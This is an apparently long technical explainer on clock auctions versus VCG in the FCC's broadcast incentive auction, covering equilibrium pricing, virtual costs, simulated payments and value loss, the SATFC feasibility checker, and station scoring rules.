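In the table's third row, the clock auction pays Centre 16, while VCG would pay 11. Milgrom and Segal nevertheless prove (Proposition 7) that clock prices are competitive in a precise sense that VCG prices can fail to meet.

Competitive equilibrium is defined here relative to the buyer's allocation rule, the procedure that turns bids into a set of winners. The clock auction's rule is greedy and rejects the worst bid first. Milgrom and Segal find the buyer's demand at given prices by applying the rule to those prices as if they were bids. The prices and winners form a competitive equilibrium for that rule if no winner's price is below its value, no loser's price is above its value, and the rule picks exactly these winners at these prices.

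If each winner's price is its clock price and each loser's price is its value, the prices are a competitive equilibrium for the auction's own rule, and no equilibrium with the same winners has higher prices (Proposition 7). These prices are also equilibrium bids in a pay-as-bid auction that uses the same rule, if the sellers know one another's values.

In the third row the prices are 8 for North, 16 for Centre and 3 for South. Dividing them by the scores gives 8, 8 and 3, so Centre ties with North and wins the tie. In the pay-as-bid auction, Centre would lose if it asked for more than 16 and would earn less if it asked for less. North could win only by bidding below 8, at a loss. South can't change the outcome, because Centre wins whenever North bids 8.

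The proof relies on the winners' privacy. One clock winner's exact bid doesn't affect another's price, so all the winners can raise their bids to their clock prices at once and still win. Under VCG, the winners can't do this. In the first row, North and South each have a VCG price of 7, but if North bid 7, South's price would drop to 3. If both bid 7, the buyer would take Centre.

Proposition 7 compares the clock auction only with other ways of pricing under the same allocation rule. That rule may be inefficient, so the buyer may still get a bad deal. At prices of 8, 16 and 3, for example, the greedy rule takes Centre for 16, although North and South together would cost 11.

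There may also be other equilibria with different winners. Milgrom and Segal show that the winners are unique if no loser can change the set of winners by raising its bid. The three-station rule meets this condition.

The assumption that sellers know one another's values also matters, because in a real pay-as-bid auction they have to guess, and the results can be far worse. According to *At What Cost?* (2026), equilibrium bids in first-price procurement can rise so high that the suppliers' costs no longer affect who wins, and the resulting inefficiency has no upper limit. Even if the buyer refuses bids above the highest possible cost, the total cost can be $1 + (R-1)/e^2$ times the minimum, where $R$ is the ratio of the highest possible cost to the lowest. For $R = 10$, that is about 2.2 times the minimum.

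### Setting offers to lower the expected bill

A buyer who knows roughly how sellers' values are distributed can use this knowledge to pay less. Suppose it makes a single seller a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $p$. Let $F(p)$ be the probability that the seller's value is at most $p$, and let $f$ be the corresponding density. Raising the offer by a small $\delta$ adds $f(p)\,\delta$ to the chance of a sale. It costs the buyer $p\,f(p)\,\delta$ for the additional sales and $F(p)\,\delta$ in higher payments to a seller who would have accepted anyway. The cost per unit of added probability is the virtual cost:

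$$g(p) = p + \frac{F(p)}{f(p)}$$

Myerson showed that the expected total payment equals the expected sum of the winners' virtual costs, and Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz adapt this result to buying a route. The result requires that sellers' values are independent, and that the auction pays threshold prices and never offers a seller more than its highest possible value. The buyer therefore minimises its expected payment by choosing the feasible set with the lowest total virtual cost. Honest bidding remains a dominant strategy if each seller's virtual cost $g_i$ increases with its value.

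A clock auction can do this by running a common clock $q$ and offering seller $i$ the price $g_i^{-1}(q)$, so that the seller with the highest virtual cost exits first. Under matroid constraints, this auction minimises total virtual cost, by the same argument used earlier for total value, so no auction with these sellers has a lower expected payment.

Take the earlier buyer who needs one of two items, where A's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and B's anywhere from 5 to 15. The clock offers $q/2$ to A and $(q+5)/2$ to B. The averages over all possible values are:

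| Auction | Average payment | Average value loss |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 10.21 | 4.79 |
| VCG, paying A at most 10 | 8.96 | 4.79 |
| Clock with virtual costs | 8.59 | 5.00 |

Most of the saving comes from the cap, which loses no value because A would never refuse 10. In a clock auction, the opening offer acts as the cap. The rest comes from sometimes buying B when A is worth less, which loses some efficiency.

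Virtual costs also explain a result by Janson and Sorkin. If sellers' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and the same maximum, VCG pays on average at least twice what the items it buys are worth to their owners, and exactly twice if the buyer needs a basis of a matroid with no indispensable seller. A seller with value $v$ then has virtual cost $2v$. In a matroid, each winner's price is the value of some other seller, so it never exceeds the maximum and Myerson's formula gives exactly double. With complements, a VCG price can exceed the maximum, which raises the average payment above double.

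When sellers are not substitutes, a clock auction can lower the buyer's expected payment but isn't guaranteed to minimise it. In the knapsack case, where seller $i$ has size $w_i$, the buyer can offer seller $i$ a price of $g_i^{-1}(w_i q)$. This applies Dantzig's rule to virtual costs, so the earlier knapsack bound limits the excess in total virtual cost.

The possible savings are largest for routes. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz consider two separate routes of $n$ links, with link costs drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Under VCG, the average payment per link grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so with 512 links the buyer pays each winner more than 25 for a link that costs about 1. In the auction with the lowest expected payment, the average payment grows only like $\log n$. That auction gives a link with cost $x$ a virtual cost of $e^x + x - 1$, so an owner who asks for 3 instead of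 1 raises the link's virtual cost from 2.7 to 22. This stops one owner from claiming the whole difference between the two routes. But this auction compares sums over whole routes, and no clock auction can carry it out exactly.

The same distribution shows how a score might depend on a seller's size. Suppose three sellers have exponentially distributed values with means of 1, 2 and 4. When the clock is at 10, the best offers are about 2.2, 3.0 and 3.8. The offers rise much less than in proportion to the means, so sellers with higher mean values are more likely to leave.

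All of these calculations need a distribution that the buyer may not know. The buyer can learn about it during a clock auction, because sellers who exit reveal their values. If values in different regions are related, the buyer can use early exits in one region to cap offers in another, which economists call yardstick competition. Milgrom and Segal considered using such caps in the FCC's auction for regions with few competing stations, but the idea was too complex to adopt.

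## How close did clock auctions come to VCG when both were simulated?

Researchers who worked on the FCC's auction simulated VCG and a clock auction with the FCC's scores on the television stations around New York. Their simulations are the best evidence of how these two designs compare on a real map. On average, the clock auction lost about 5% more value than VCG and paid sellers about a quarter less. It used less than a thousandth of VCG's computing time.

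### The simulated region

The researchers could not compute VCG exactly for the whole country, so they used only some of the stations. They started with the UHF stations in New York City, one of the most crowded parts of the interference map, and added every UHF station within two links of them. Two stations are linked if they would interfere on at least one pair of channels.

The region within two links is large. In *Assessing Economic Outcomes*, Newman and colleagues describe it as 218 stations running roughly from Buffalo to Brunswick, Maine, and south to Suffolk, Virginia, including Boston, Philadelphia and Washington. Milgrom and Segal's version has 202 stations, each linked on average to 46 others, nearly a quarter of the region.

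All the simulations with a VCG benchmark tried to clear 21 channels (126 MHz), the FCC's first target. Stations remaining on air then had to fit into UHF channels 14 to 29. In *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, the integer program for 218 stations had 2,465 variables, or about 11 usable channels per station, and 78,717 constraints. Of the constraints, 218 dealt with giving each station a single channel, and the rest were interference rules.

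The researchers didn't know what the stations were worth to their owners, so they drew values at random from a statistical model. The model comes from *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (2016), by Doraszelski, Seim, Sinkinson and Wang, who estimated stations' cash flows from several data sources. It sets each station's value to the higher of its worth as a business, based on cash flow, and its "stick value", the worth of the licence and tower alone. Stick value can be the better guide for non-commercial stations.

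A value profile assigns each station a random value. The researchers ran both VCG and the clock auction on each profile, then divided the clock auction's value loss and payments by VCG's. A profile with unusually expensive stations therefore affects both the numerator and the denominator of each ratio.

Each simulated owner had one station and could only sell it or stay in the UHF band. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in both auctions under these conditions, so the simulations had owners bid truthfully and didn't require guesses about how they would behave.

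### Value loss and payments

Three publications report results, with different numbers of stations and profiles.

| Publication | Stations | Profiles | Value loss above VCG's | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues, *Assessing Economic Outcomes* | 218 | 5 | 5% without scores, about 7% with the FCC's scores | 31% lower with the FCC's scores than without |
| *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* | 218 | 20 | 4.8% on average | 24% lower than VCG on average |
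| Milgrom and Segal | 202 | 5 | 0.8% to 10.0%, 5% on average | 14% to 30% lower than VCG, 24% on average |

The clock auctions in the last two rows used the FCC's scores or opening prices. *Assessing Economic Outcomes* inverts the formula for the value loss ratio, putting the optimal loss in the numerator, but correctly states in the text that the ratio is never below 1.

The three publications are not independent tests. They share some authors, and all their value profiles come from one model. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman and colleagues also note that Milgrom and Segal's paper contained no new experiments. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* has the largest sample, with 20 value profiles.

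With equal scores, a clock auction loses nothing on a matroid apart from small errors due to the price steps, so the 5% loss without scores roughly indicates how far the New York map is from being a matroid. Time-outs explain very little of the loss, because the feasibility checker solved 99.978% of the problems in the New York simulations. Nearly all of the loss must come from releasing stations one at a time without ever comparing groups of stations.

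A 5% average is much better than the theoretical worst cases, where the ratio can be as high as the number of stations bought. But a buyer usually runs an auction once, and the extra loss in Milgrom and Segal's five simulations ranged from almost nothing to 10%.

The effect of the FCC's scores on value loss is uncertain. On the five profiles in *Assessing Economic Outcomes*, the average ratio was about 2% higher with the scores than without them. But the average with the FCC's prices over 20 profiles, 1.048, is no higher than the average without scores over the five. The samples are too small to tell whether the 2% difference is real.

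The percentages for payments and value loss are taken from different totals. VCG pays each winner at least its value, so its total payment is at least as large as its value loss. A 24% cut in payments is therefore at least five times as large, in dollars, as a 4.8% rise in value loss.

### Computing time

Milgrom and Segal report that the average VCG run took more than 90 days of processor time and the average clock auction took 1.5 hours, so VCG took more than 1,400 times as long. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* gives a consistent total. Its 80 New York simulations, 20 of which were VCG auctions, took over five years of processor time. Almost all of this was for VCG, at about three months per VCG run.

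VCG needed at most 203 optimisations, the number required if all 202 stations won, so each took more than 10 hours on average. The same processor could have run seven complete clock auctions in that time.

The waiting time is shorter than the processor time for both designs because much of the work can run in parallel. With 18 copies of the checker running on eight cores each, a simulated clock auction took about 7 minutes.

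Specialists had spent years tuning the checker to this interference map, while the VCG runs used CPLEX, a general commercial optimiser. The tuning explains little of the gap in the New York region, though, because an off-the-shelf solver gave nearly the same clock results there, also in a small fraction of VCG's computing time.

The difference in computing time grows with the size of the map. A national clock auction took about 6 hours of processor time, only four times as long as the regional one. Milgrom and Segal report that weeks of processor time were not enough for a sufficiently precise national VCG calculation. Some of the clock auction's checks timed out, but they say this had no substantial effect on overall efficiency or cost.

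### Where the lower payments come from

The FCC's scores seem to account for the whole saving. In *Assessing Economic Outcomes*, Newman and colleagues report that scored auctions cost 68.8% as much as unscored ones on average. If a scored auction pays 76% of what VCG pays, as in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, then an unscored auction pays about

$$\frac{0.760}{0.688} \approx 1.10$$

times as much as VCG. This estimate is rough, because it combines averages from two samples, and it may not hold for every profile. Still, it suggests that a clock auction making the same offer to every station would have cost the buyer about 10% more than VCG.

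Adding a clock with equal scores to the earlier example, with values of 3 for North, 10 for Centre and 3 for South, shows how this can happen. All three auctions buy North and South:

| Auction | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with equal scores | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| VCG | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Clock with a score of 2 for Centre | 5 | 5 | 10 |

With equal scores, Centre's exit sets a price of 10 for each of the two small stations it shuts out. In a region with a few very valuable big-city stations and many cheaper ones, the buyer could pay for this many times over. Scores reduce the cost by making lower offers to the cheaper stations. The FCC's score for station $s$ was

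$$w_s = A\sqrt{\text{interference}_s \times \text{population}_s},$$

where the interference term reflects how many constraints the station is part of, and $A$ is a constant that gives the highest-scoring station a score of one million. Suppose that two neighbouring stations have the same interference term, but one reaches four times as many people. The larger station then has twice the score. If its exit freezes the smaller one, the smaller station receives half of the larger one's value instead of all of it.

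Large price steps may explain part of the 31% difference between scored and unscored auctions. In the unscored simulations, every station's opening offer was \$900 million, the same as the highest-scoring station's in the scored ones. Every unscored price below \$180 million therefore fell in steps of \$9 million, and a station can freeze up to one step above the price at which its rival left. These steps were large compared with the average station value in Milgrom and Segal's data, about \$66 million. In a scored auction, the price for a station with a tenth of the top score falls in steps of only \$0.9 million at low prices. Smaller steps in the unscored auction would probably have reduced its cost somewhat.

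The comparison with VCG also favours the clock auction because the FCC set its scores using public information about stations' audiences to guess which owners would accept less, while the VCG benchmark ignores this information. A sealed-bid auction could use it too, by dividing each bid by the station's score, choosing the feasible set with the lowest total and paying threshold prices. Truthful bidding would remain a dominant strategy. The buyer would still have to solve optimisation problems as hard as VCG's, so this wasn't a practical alternative for the FCC, but it might be in a smaller purchase. The simulations therefore don't show that a clock auction costs less than the best sealed-bid auction a buyer could run.

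The FCC's scores also might not save money in general. In later national simulations with a different model of stations' values, auctions with the FCC's scores cost more on average than auctions with equal scores.

### How far the results can be trusted

The comparison with VCG depends on one model of station values, and some of that model's predictions were wrong. Newman and colleagues drew 10,000 value profiles from it and found that an average of 1,416 UHF stations would accept the FCC's opening offers, but 930 did in the real auction. They fitted a second model to the bids the FCC later released. It predicts 877, but nobody has used it to compare the clock auction with VCG.

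The simulated payments did not match the real ones either. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* reports how much more the simulated national auctions cost with weaker solvers, in dollars and as a ratio. Together, these figures imply that the simulated auctions with the FCC's checker paid about \$2 billion on average to clear 84 MHz. The real auction paid \$10.05 billion to clear the same amount. Some of the gap may come from features the simulations left out, such as the real auction's earlier stages and owners with several stations, but the model may also have undervalued the stations.

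If the model set every value too low by the same factor, correcting it would hardly change the comparison with VCG, because payments and losses would rise together in both auctions. Higher values would matter more if they led owners to decline the opening offers. Stations that don't take part must stay on air, which leaves both auctions with fewer sellers and less room for the other stations. The model could also be wrong about which stations are expensive relative to their audiences, which would affect the scored clock auction but not VCG. It is hard to predict whether these errors make the clock auction look better or worse than it should.

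The simulated clock auction's payments are probably too low because each station is assumed to have its own owner. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* uses a simplified version of the reverse auction to study companies that hold back some of their stations to raise the price of others. At the 126 MHz target, this had a large effect on prices and payouts. VCG is also vulnerable to such tactics, and none of the New York simulations measured how much they would change the difference between the two auctions.

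The choice of region and target also matters. Clearing 126 MHz, which the FCC gave up on after the first stage, is harder than clearing the final target of 84 MHz because fewer channels remain for the stations that stay on air. New York is unusually crowded, so results there may not hold in places where stations have few neighbours. The simulation also ignores stations outside the region, including all Canadian ones, which makes it easier to find channels for stations near the region's edge. *Assessing Economic Outcomes* calls its work preliminary and says it remains to be shown how robust the results are to other values, participation rates, targets and larger regions.

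The figures are also older than some of the publications that contain them. Milgrom and Segal's article appeared in a 2020 journal issue, but their September 2017 working paper, *Deferred-Acceptance Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, had already reported nearly efficient outcomes at a lower cost than VCG. The simulations in *Assessing Economic Outcomes* used interference data from November 2015.

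No one seems to have published a newer direct comparison with VCG. The largest later study, by Newman and colleagues (2024), compares versions of the clock auction with one another, mostly at national scale. But a regional comparison with VCG using the second value model looks feasible. At 90 days per run, VCG auctions for 50 value profiles would take about 12 years of processor time, while the final experiments in the 2024 study took more than 60 years.

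## How good must the feasibility checker be?

The clock auctions that came within about 5% of VCG's value loss around New York used a very good feasibility checker, SATFC, which the FCC also used in the real auction. It left only about one check in 4,500 undecided there. A weaker checker would not have changed the bidders' incentives, but it could have made the purchase much more expensive and taken more valuable stations off the air.

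### What a time-out costs

When the checker runs out of time on a station that could have been released, the station freezes too early. The six-station example shows what can happen then. One channel is available. A interferes with B, B interferes with C, and D, E and F all interfere with each other. Stations A to F have values of 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, in that order. Suppose the checker makes one mistake, at the price shown, and is otherwise perfect.

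| Time-out | Buyer takes | Value loss | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B, E, F | 80 | 120 |
| On E at 50 | B, E, F | 80 | 140 |
| On C at 55 | B, C, E, F | 120 | 175 |
| On A at 90 | A, C, E, F | 130 | 200 |

The buyer needed E anyway, so the time-out on E only raises its price from 30 to 50. The time-out on C makes the buyer buy a station it could have left on air. The time-out on A also changes later checks. With A off the air, B exits at 50 and takes the channel, so C no longer fits and freezes too.

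Honest bidding is still each owner's best strategy, but some owners gain or lose from the mistake. E's owner earns 20 more in the second row, and in the last row B's owner misses a sale that would have brought a profit of 10.

The FCC limited each check to one minute of real time, so a check that needs about a minute may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Newman and colleagues note that two simulated auctions with the same station values can therefore end differently.

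### How SATFC works

A team led by Kevin Leyton-Brown at the University of British Columbia built SATFC over several years. They quickly had a prototype, and unrelated legal and logistical delays to the auction gave them time to refine it. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* describes the design.

SATFC turns each check into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which generalises 3-SAT by letting a condition involve any number of variables. The problem has the same variables and interference rules as the integer program for VCG, but it has nothing to maximise and requires every station to get a channel. SATFC can leave out the condition that no station gets two channels, because a station given two can use either.

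SATFC relies heavily on the existing channel plan for the stations on air. The simplest attempt keeps every other station on its current channel and tries each channel for the station being added. In the team's national simulations, this settled more than 97% of the checks in the UHF band. If it fails, SATFC can let the added station's neighbours change channels, then their neighbours, and so on, while all other stations keep theirs. Any plan found this way is valid, but a failure doesn't prove that no valid plan exists, since the solution may require changing the channel of a more distant station. SATFC can also start a local search from the old plan. Local search repairs a complete but faulty assignment by small changes, so a nearly correct starting point helps.

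SATFC can also shrink the problem before solving it:

- It deletes a channel from a station's list if some neighbour would then have no channel left to use.
- It removes stations that will always fit. A station with ten possible channels and three neighbours, each able to block at most two of them, can wait until the end.
- It splits the map into parts that don't interfere with each other. Only the part containing the newcomer needs solving, because the old plan covers the rest.

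The first two steps cut links in the map, so they often make the relevant part much smaller.

The last shortcut, containment caching, reuses past answers. There are about $10^{900}$ possible sets of stations, and the team found that exactly the same problem rarely came up in two different simulated auctions, even after hundreds of them. But the answer for one set also gives the answer for many others. If a set of stations fits, every smaller set within it fits under the same plan. If a set doesn't fit, no larger set containing it fits either. SATFC therefore looks for a stored workable set that contains the new one, or a stored unworkable set inside it. An ordinary lookup table can't do this, because a huge number of stored sets could match a single new one, so the team devised a search method for it.

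These choices, together with the settings of the underlying SAT solvers, gave the team 191 parameters to set. They automated most of this work. A configuration program tried many combinations on problems from the FCC's private auction simulations. A second program, Hydra, then built a set of solvers one at a time, searching each time for the version that would most improve the set. A version that was poor overall could still be included if it solved cases the others missed. After eight rounds there were eight solvers, enough to occupy a standard eight-core workstation.

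Some of the eight solvers are built on clasp, which searches systematically and can prove that no plan exists. The others are built on SATenstein, which uses local search and can find plans but cannot prove that none exists.

### Ten thousand hard checks

The team tested SATFC on 10,000 checks drawn at random from 20 simulated national auctions, leaving out every check that the simplest attempt could settle. SATFC solved 87.7% of them within a second and 96.0% within a minute. It found a channel plan in 9,482 cases, proved that none existed in 121, and ran out of time in 397.

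The best of 20 off-the-shelf SAT solvers, Gnovelty+PCL, solved 80.0% of the feasibility problems in a minute. CPLEX and Gurobi, commercial optimisers of the kind the FCC first considered, each solved fewer than half. The lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) likewise explain that a special solver was built because general ones, though they did well, timed out on too many typical cases.

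SATFC's advantage of eight processor cores explains little of the difference, since all 20 other solvers running side by side solved only 81.6% of the problems. The choice of test problems was also reasonably fair to the other solvers, because the team tuned SATFC on the FCC's simulations but tested it on problems from its own simulator. However, the other solvers ran with their default settings, and most improved at least somewhat with tuning.

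### Why solving 98% of checks is not enough

The team then ran whole auctions with SATFC and two other checkers. One was picoSAT, a general SAT solver that other researchers had used to study the auction. The other was a greedy checker that never moves a station once it has a channel. The table gives averages over 20 sets of station values for each map, with payments and value loss as multiples of SATFC's.

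| Map | Checker | Checks solved | Payments | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York region | SATFC | 99.978% | 1 | 1 |
| New York region | picoSAT | 99.945% | about 1 | about 1 |
| New York region | Greedy | 99.118% | 1.74 | 1.37 |
| National | SATFC | 99.902% | 1 | 1 |
| National | picoSAT | 99.765% | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| National | Greedy | 98.031% | 3.55 | 2.85 |

On the national map, the greedy checker cost the buyer \$5.1 billion more than SATFC and lost \$2.0 billion more in value. PicoSAT cost \$987 million more than SATFC and lost \$469 million more in value. SATFC did better than both checkers on cost and value in every national simulation. In their earlier study of the area around New York, which used five sets of values, Newman and colleagues similarly found that the greedy checker cost 1.73 times as much as SATFC and lost 1.42 times as much value.

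A checker can solve 98% of its checks and still do this much damage because a station must pass again in each round, and one failure is final. If every station passed 49 checks and failed the 50th, the checker would have solved 98% of its problems, but the buyer would have bought every station. The share of checks solved is therefore a poor guide to an auction's outcome, and results on hard cases are more informative.

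How good the checker must be also depends on the size of the auction. Around New York, picoSAT gave the same result as SATFC for 18 of the 20 sets of values and differed only slightly for the other two. Nationally, using picoSAT instead of SATFC raised the buyer's bill by half. A buyer with a couple of hundred sellers might therefore do just as well with free general-purpose software.

If these multiples had held in the real auction, picoSAT would have raised the FCC's payments from \$10.05 billion to about \$15 billion. The carriers' \$19.8 billion would still have covered that and the roughly \$2 billion the FCC needed for its expenses and for moving stations to new channels. The greedy checker would have raised the payments to nearly \$36 billion, so the FCC would have had to clear fewer channels. These estimates are rough, because payments in the simulated auctions were about a fifth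 of those in the real one.

### A larger test

The national results came from 60 simulations. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,300. They tested six checkers, adding Gnovelty+PCL, CPLEX and Gurobi to the original three. They used both the older model of station values and the one they had fitted to the FCC's released bids, and ran auctions with and without the VHF band, the less desirable channels to which a station could move for a smaller payment.

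In every setting, the solvers ranked in the same order on payments and on value loss as they did on the 10,000 hard checks. SATFC gave lower payments and a lower value loss than every other solver in every simulation. Replacing it with Gnovelty+PCL, the best alternative, raised both average payments and average value loss by 22% to 45%, depending on the setting.

The auctions that included VHF needed an assumption about how much less a VHF channel is worth to a station than a UHF one. Under three variations on that assumption, using Gnovelty+PCL increased both measures by 48% to 55% on average, slightly more than the 44% in the original run. The standard deviation was about 30 percentage points or more each time, so the increase in a single auction could be far from the average.

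The study measures SATFC's advantage over software that anyone could have downloaded, and a buyer has to choose between the two at the start. It can't separate the contributions of the old plan, the cache and the tuning. Every checker made the simplest attempt before starting its own search, so even the weakest got some help from the old plan. As in the earlier test, Newman and colleagues left the other solvers at their default settings, and some tuning would probably have narrowed the gap.

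### When a better checker gives a worse result

A better checker doesn't always help. Newman and colleagues prove this with an example of four equally valuable stations, and the same can happen when the values differ. Suppose four stations have equal scores. A is worth 11, B and C are worth 10 each, and D is worth 12. The available channels can hold B, C and D together, or A and D together, but A can't share them with B or C.

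With a perfect checker, D exits at 12 and A exits at 11. B and C no longer fit, so their prices freeze at 11 each. The buyer pays 22 and the value loss is 20.

Now suppose the checker can't find the plan that holds A and D. When D exits, A freezes at 12. B and C both exit at 10, and the buyer pays 12 for a value loss of 11. The weaker checker has nearly halved both the payment and the value loss.

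The perfect checker does worse because releasing A, which blocks both B and C, is a mistake that the time-out happens to prevent. But time-outs don't tend to fall on the stations the auction ought to buy, so they usually cause additional mistakes. This fits the simulations, in which SATFC did better in every paired comparison.

### Why more time would have brought little

SATFC still left some checks undecided, so the FCC might have gained by giving it more time for each one. But raising the time limit wasn't practical, because 1,030 stations bid in the first round and the checks had to run one after another. With a limit of one hour per check, that round could have taken more than 42 days.

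Newman and colleagues tried two other ways to give the checker more time. One was to let it retry an undecided check in later rounds, when the problem may be easier because other stations' exits have left fewer possibilities to search. Meanwhile, the station's offer keeps falling, but the amount it would receive stays the same until the checker finds a plan that includes the station. Stations still have reason to bid honestly, because a station's payment falls only when it is free to leave. The auction's designers had considered this rule and rejected it because the one they chose was simpler to explain to bidders. In simulations of the UHF band alone, the rule reduced average payments and value loss by about 0.5% to 1%.

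The other method, "first to finish", uses the time that easy checks leave over. The checks for all the stations start at once, and each can run until the round ends. The auction processes a station's answer as soon as its check finishes. If the station exits, the remaining checks restart with that station on air. Hard checks therefore come last and get most of the round, and the order doesn't affect bidders' incentives. The team proposed the idea to the FCC late in the auction's design, but the FCC had already published its rules.

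Running every check at once with SATFC would take around 10,000 processors. Solving the easy cases first would greatly reduce this, because in the simulations no round had more than 27 stations whose checks took longer than a second. At eight processors each, those 27 stations would need 216 processors.

With an hour per round, "first to finish" reduced both payments and value loss by about 1% under the older model of station values. Under the newer model, value loss fell by 1% but payments rose by 0.5%. Each model was simulated only 20 times and the results were noisy, so the effect on payments could be zero.

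The gains are small because most of the checks that SATFC fails to settle quickly seem to have no solution. Newman and colleagues infer this because the solvers rarely found a plan near the end of their one-minute limit. A time-out does no harm when no solution exists. They expect the first-to-finish method to help more with a weaker checker, or in a larger auction with harder checks.

### What newer solvers might change

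No published simulation appears to have run the auction with a solver newer than SATFC. The small gains from extra solving time suggest that even a much faster solver would have improved the FCC's result only slightly. A newer solver could matter more to the next buyer, who must decide whether general software is now good enough and how much a special checker would cost to build.

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, tested both possibilities. They had an AI coding agent write a specialist solver from scratch for each of 189 families of SAT problems, including station repacking. They then compared each specialist with recent winners of the SAT Competition, the field's main contest, giving every solver ten minutes per problem on a single processor core.

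Across all the families, the specialists' average score was about five times better than that of the best competition winner for each family. But on station repacking, the best competition winner solved 1,673 of 1,969 problems (85%), while the best of three specialists solved 1,402 (71%). That specialist combines the same two approaches as SATFC, trying a randomised local search first and falling back on a systematic one.

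Green and colleagues did not run SATFC, so these figures don't directly show how either solver would compare with it. Their problems may also differ from the 10,000 in SATFC's test. Still, SATFC solved 96% of its hard cases with one minute on eight cores, which is slightly less processor time than the other solvers' ten minutes on one core. Current general solvers therefore don't seem to have removed the need for special design. One likely reason is that the solvers in the 2026 test received only the formula, without the previous channel plan or a store of past answers.

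The specialists cost an average of \$37 each and took about an hour and a half apiece to produce, whereas SATFC took several years. An agent that also had the old plan might do much better on station repacking, but nobody has reported trying this.

How a buyer encodes the problem may also matter. *SAT Encodings for Bandwidth Coloring* (2026) studies a related channel-assignment problem, in which some pairs of stations must be a minimum number of channels apart. It compares 36 configurations on 51 problems using the same modern solver. The best three outperformed the two leading earlier SAT methods, so improving the formula, which SATFC's designers kept simple, may bring further gains.

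A buyer can also use software that it doesn't fully trust, because a channel plan is easy to test and a false "no" does no more harm than a time-out. Green and colleagues required their solvers to prove every "no", but a clock auction could run without those proofs.

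## How do opening prices, scores and changing targets affect the outcome?

Before bidding starts, a buyer running a clock auction has to set each seller's score, the opening clock price and a target for how much to buy. Simulations run after the FCC's auction suggest that the scores may have raised the FCC's costs, and that starting with too high a target probably raised them too.

### What the score is for

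The FCC's score was proportional to the square root of the product of the number of people a station reached and its interference index. The FCC included the interference term to reduce value loss by letting stations that cause little interference exit early and stay on air. It included the population term to reduce payments by offering less to owners with few viewers, who will often accept less. This is a rough version of ranking sellers by virtual cost.

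The population term is a guess at what the stations are worth to their owners. Suppose two stations interfere with each other, only one channel is left, and both have the same interference index. Large reaches four times as many people as Small, so Large's score is 2 and Small's is 1. The table shows which station the FCC would buy and at what price, in millions of dollars.

| Small's value | Large's value | With equal scores | With scores of 1 and 2 |
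|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | Small for 50 | Small for 25 |
| 30 | 50 | Small for 50 | Large for 60 |
| 60 | 50 | Large for 60 | Large for 120 |

The scores halve the bill in the first row, where Large is worth more than twice as much as Small. In the second row, Small exits first although it is worth less, so the FCC buys the wrong station and pays more for it. In the third row, the FCC buys the right station at double the price.

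The Equal Opportunity for Broadcasters Coalition, a group of owners of lower-powered stations with small audiences, fought the population term because it cut their opening offers.

### Four scoring rules compared

Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that, in their New York simulations, making every station the same offer instead of using the FCC's scores would have raised payments by 36% to 54%, with a small and ambiguous effect on value loss. But the simulations used only the older model of station values, which economists had estimated from cash flows and station sales.

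In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman and colleagues tested the scores on the national map with both that model and their own, fitted to the bids the FCC released. They compared the FCC's rule with three others: the square root of interference alone, the square root of population alone, and equal scores. They ran each rule on the same 50 sets of station values, with and without the VHF band. The table gives their average results relative to the FCC's rule.

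| Value model | Bands | Alternative rule | Payments | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | UHF and VHF | Interference only | 24% higher | 11% higher |
| Older | UHF and VHF | Equal scores | nearly 50% higher | 25% higher |
| Older | UHF only | Interference only | 7% lower | 1% lower |
| Bid-based | UHF and VHF | Equal scores | 12% lower | 6% lower |
| Bid-based | UHF and VHF | Population only | 4% lower | 6% lower |
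| Bid-based | UHF only | Interference only | 5% lower | 3% lower |

Population scoring clearly helped only under the older model with VHF included. Under the bid-based model, all three alternatives had lower payments and less value loss than the FCC's rule, whichever bands the auction covered. The population-only figures come from a robustness check in the study's appendix, and the others from its results section. The figures in the study's introduction are different, and the rules being compared there aren't fully specified. They include a 39% penalty for not using population scoring in the favourable setting.

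Results under the bid-based model varied a lot across sets of values. For the population-only rule, the standard deviation was 19 percentage points for payments and 8 for value loss. With 50 pairs of auctions, a 4% saving could easily be due to chance, but a 6% drop in value loss is too large to be explained that way.

The two models probably give different results because audience size predicts the relative value of neighbouring stations better in one than in the other. In the model Leyton-Brown and colleagues describe, apparently the older one, value grows roughly in line with population, and stations in the same area have similar values per viewer. A station with four times its neighbour's audience is then usually worth more than twice as much, as in the first row of the Small and Large example. In the bid-based model, each station's value per viewer is a separate random draw from a very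 wide distribution, so the second and third rows come up much more often.

Neither model is clearly right. The bid-based model comes much closer to the number of stations that actually took part, but it ignores whether a station is in a rich area and whether it is commercial. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that both probably matter. If neighbouring stations have similar values per viewer, the model understates how well population scoring performs.

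The results also partly support the FCC's choice. In the three settings where another rule did better, the FCC's rule cost at most about 14% more than the best one. Equal scores, the best rule in one setting, cost nearly 50% more than the FCC's rule in another. A buyer that didn't know which model was right could reasonably have preferred the FCC's rule because it carried less risk.

All four rules fix each station's score in advance. In theory, a buyer can also adjust scores during the auction as it learns from exits, as long as no offer rises. Newman and colleagues suggest this as future work because none of the fixed rules was best everywhere.

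### Sellers without competition

Scores can do little to lower the price of a seller that the buyer needs from the start. Suppose a region has one channel left and a station outside the auction has to stay on it. A neighbouring station that interferes with it is worth 5 to its owner and gets an opening offer of 60. In the first round the feasibility checker finds no channel for the neighbour, so its price freezes at 60 and the owner makes a profit of 55. VCG would also need a ceiling price for such a seller. In a clock auction the opening offer is the ceiling, so a high opening offer can make the purchase very expensive where there is little competition.

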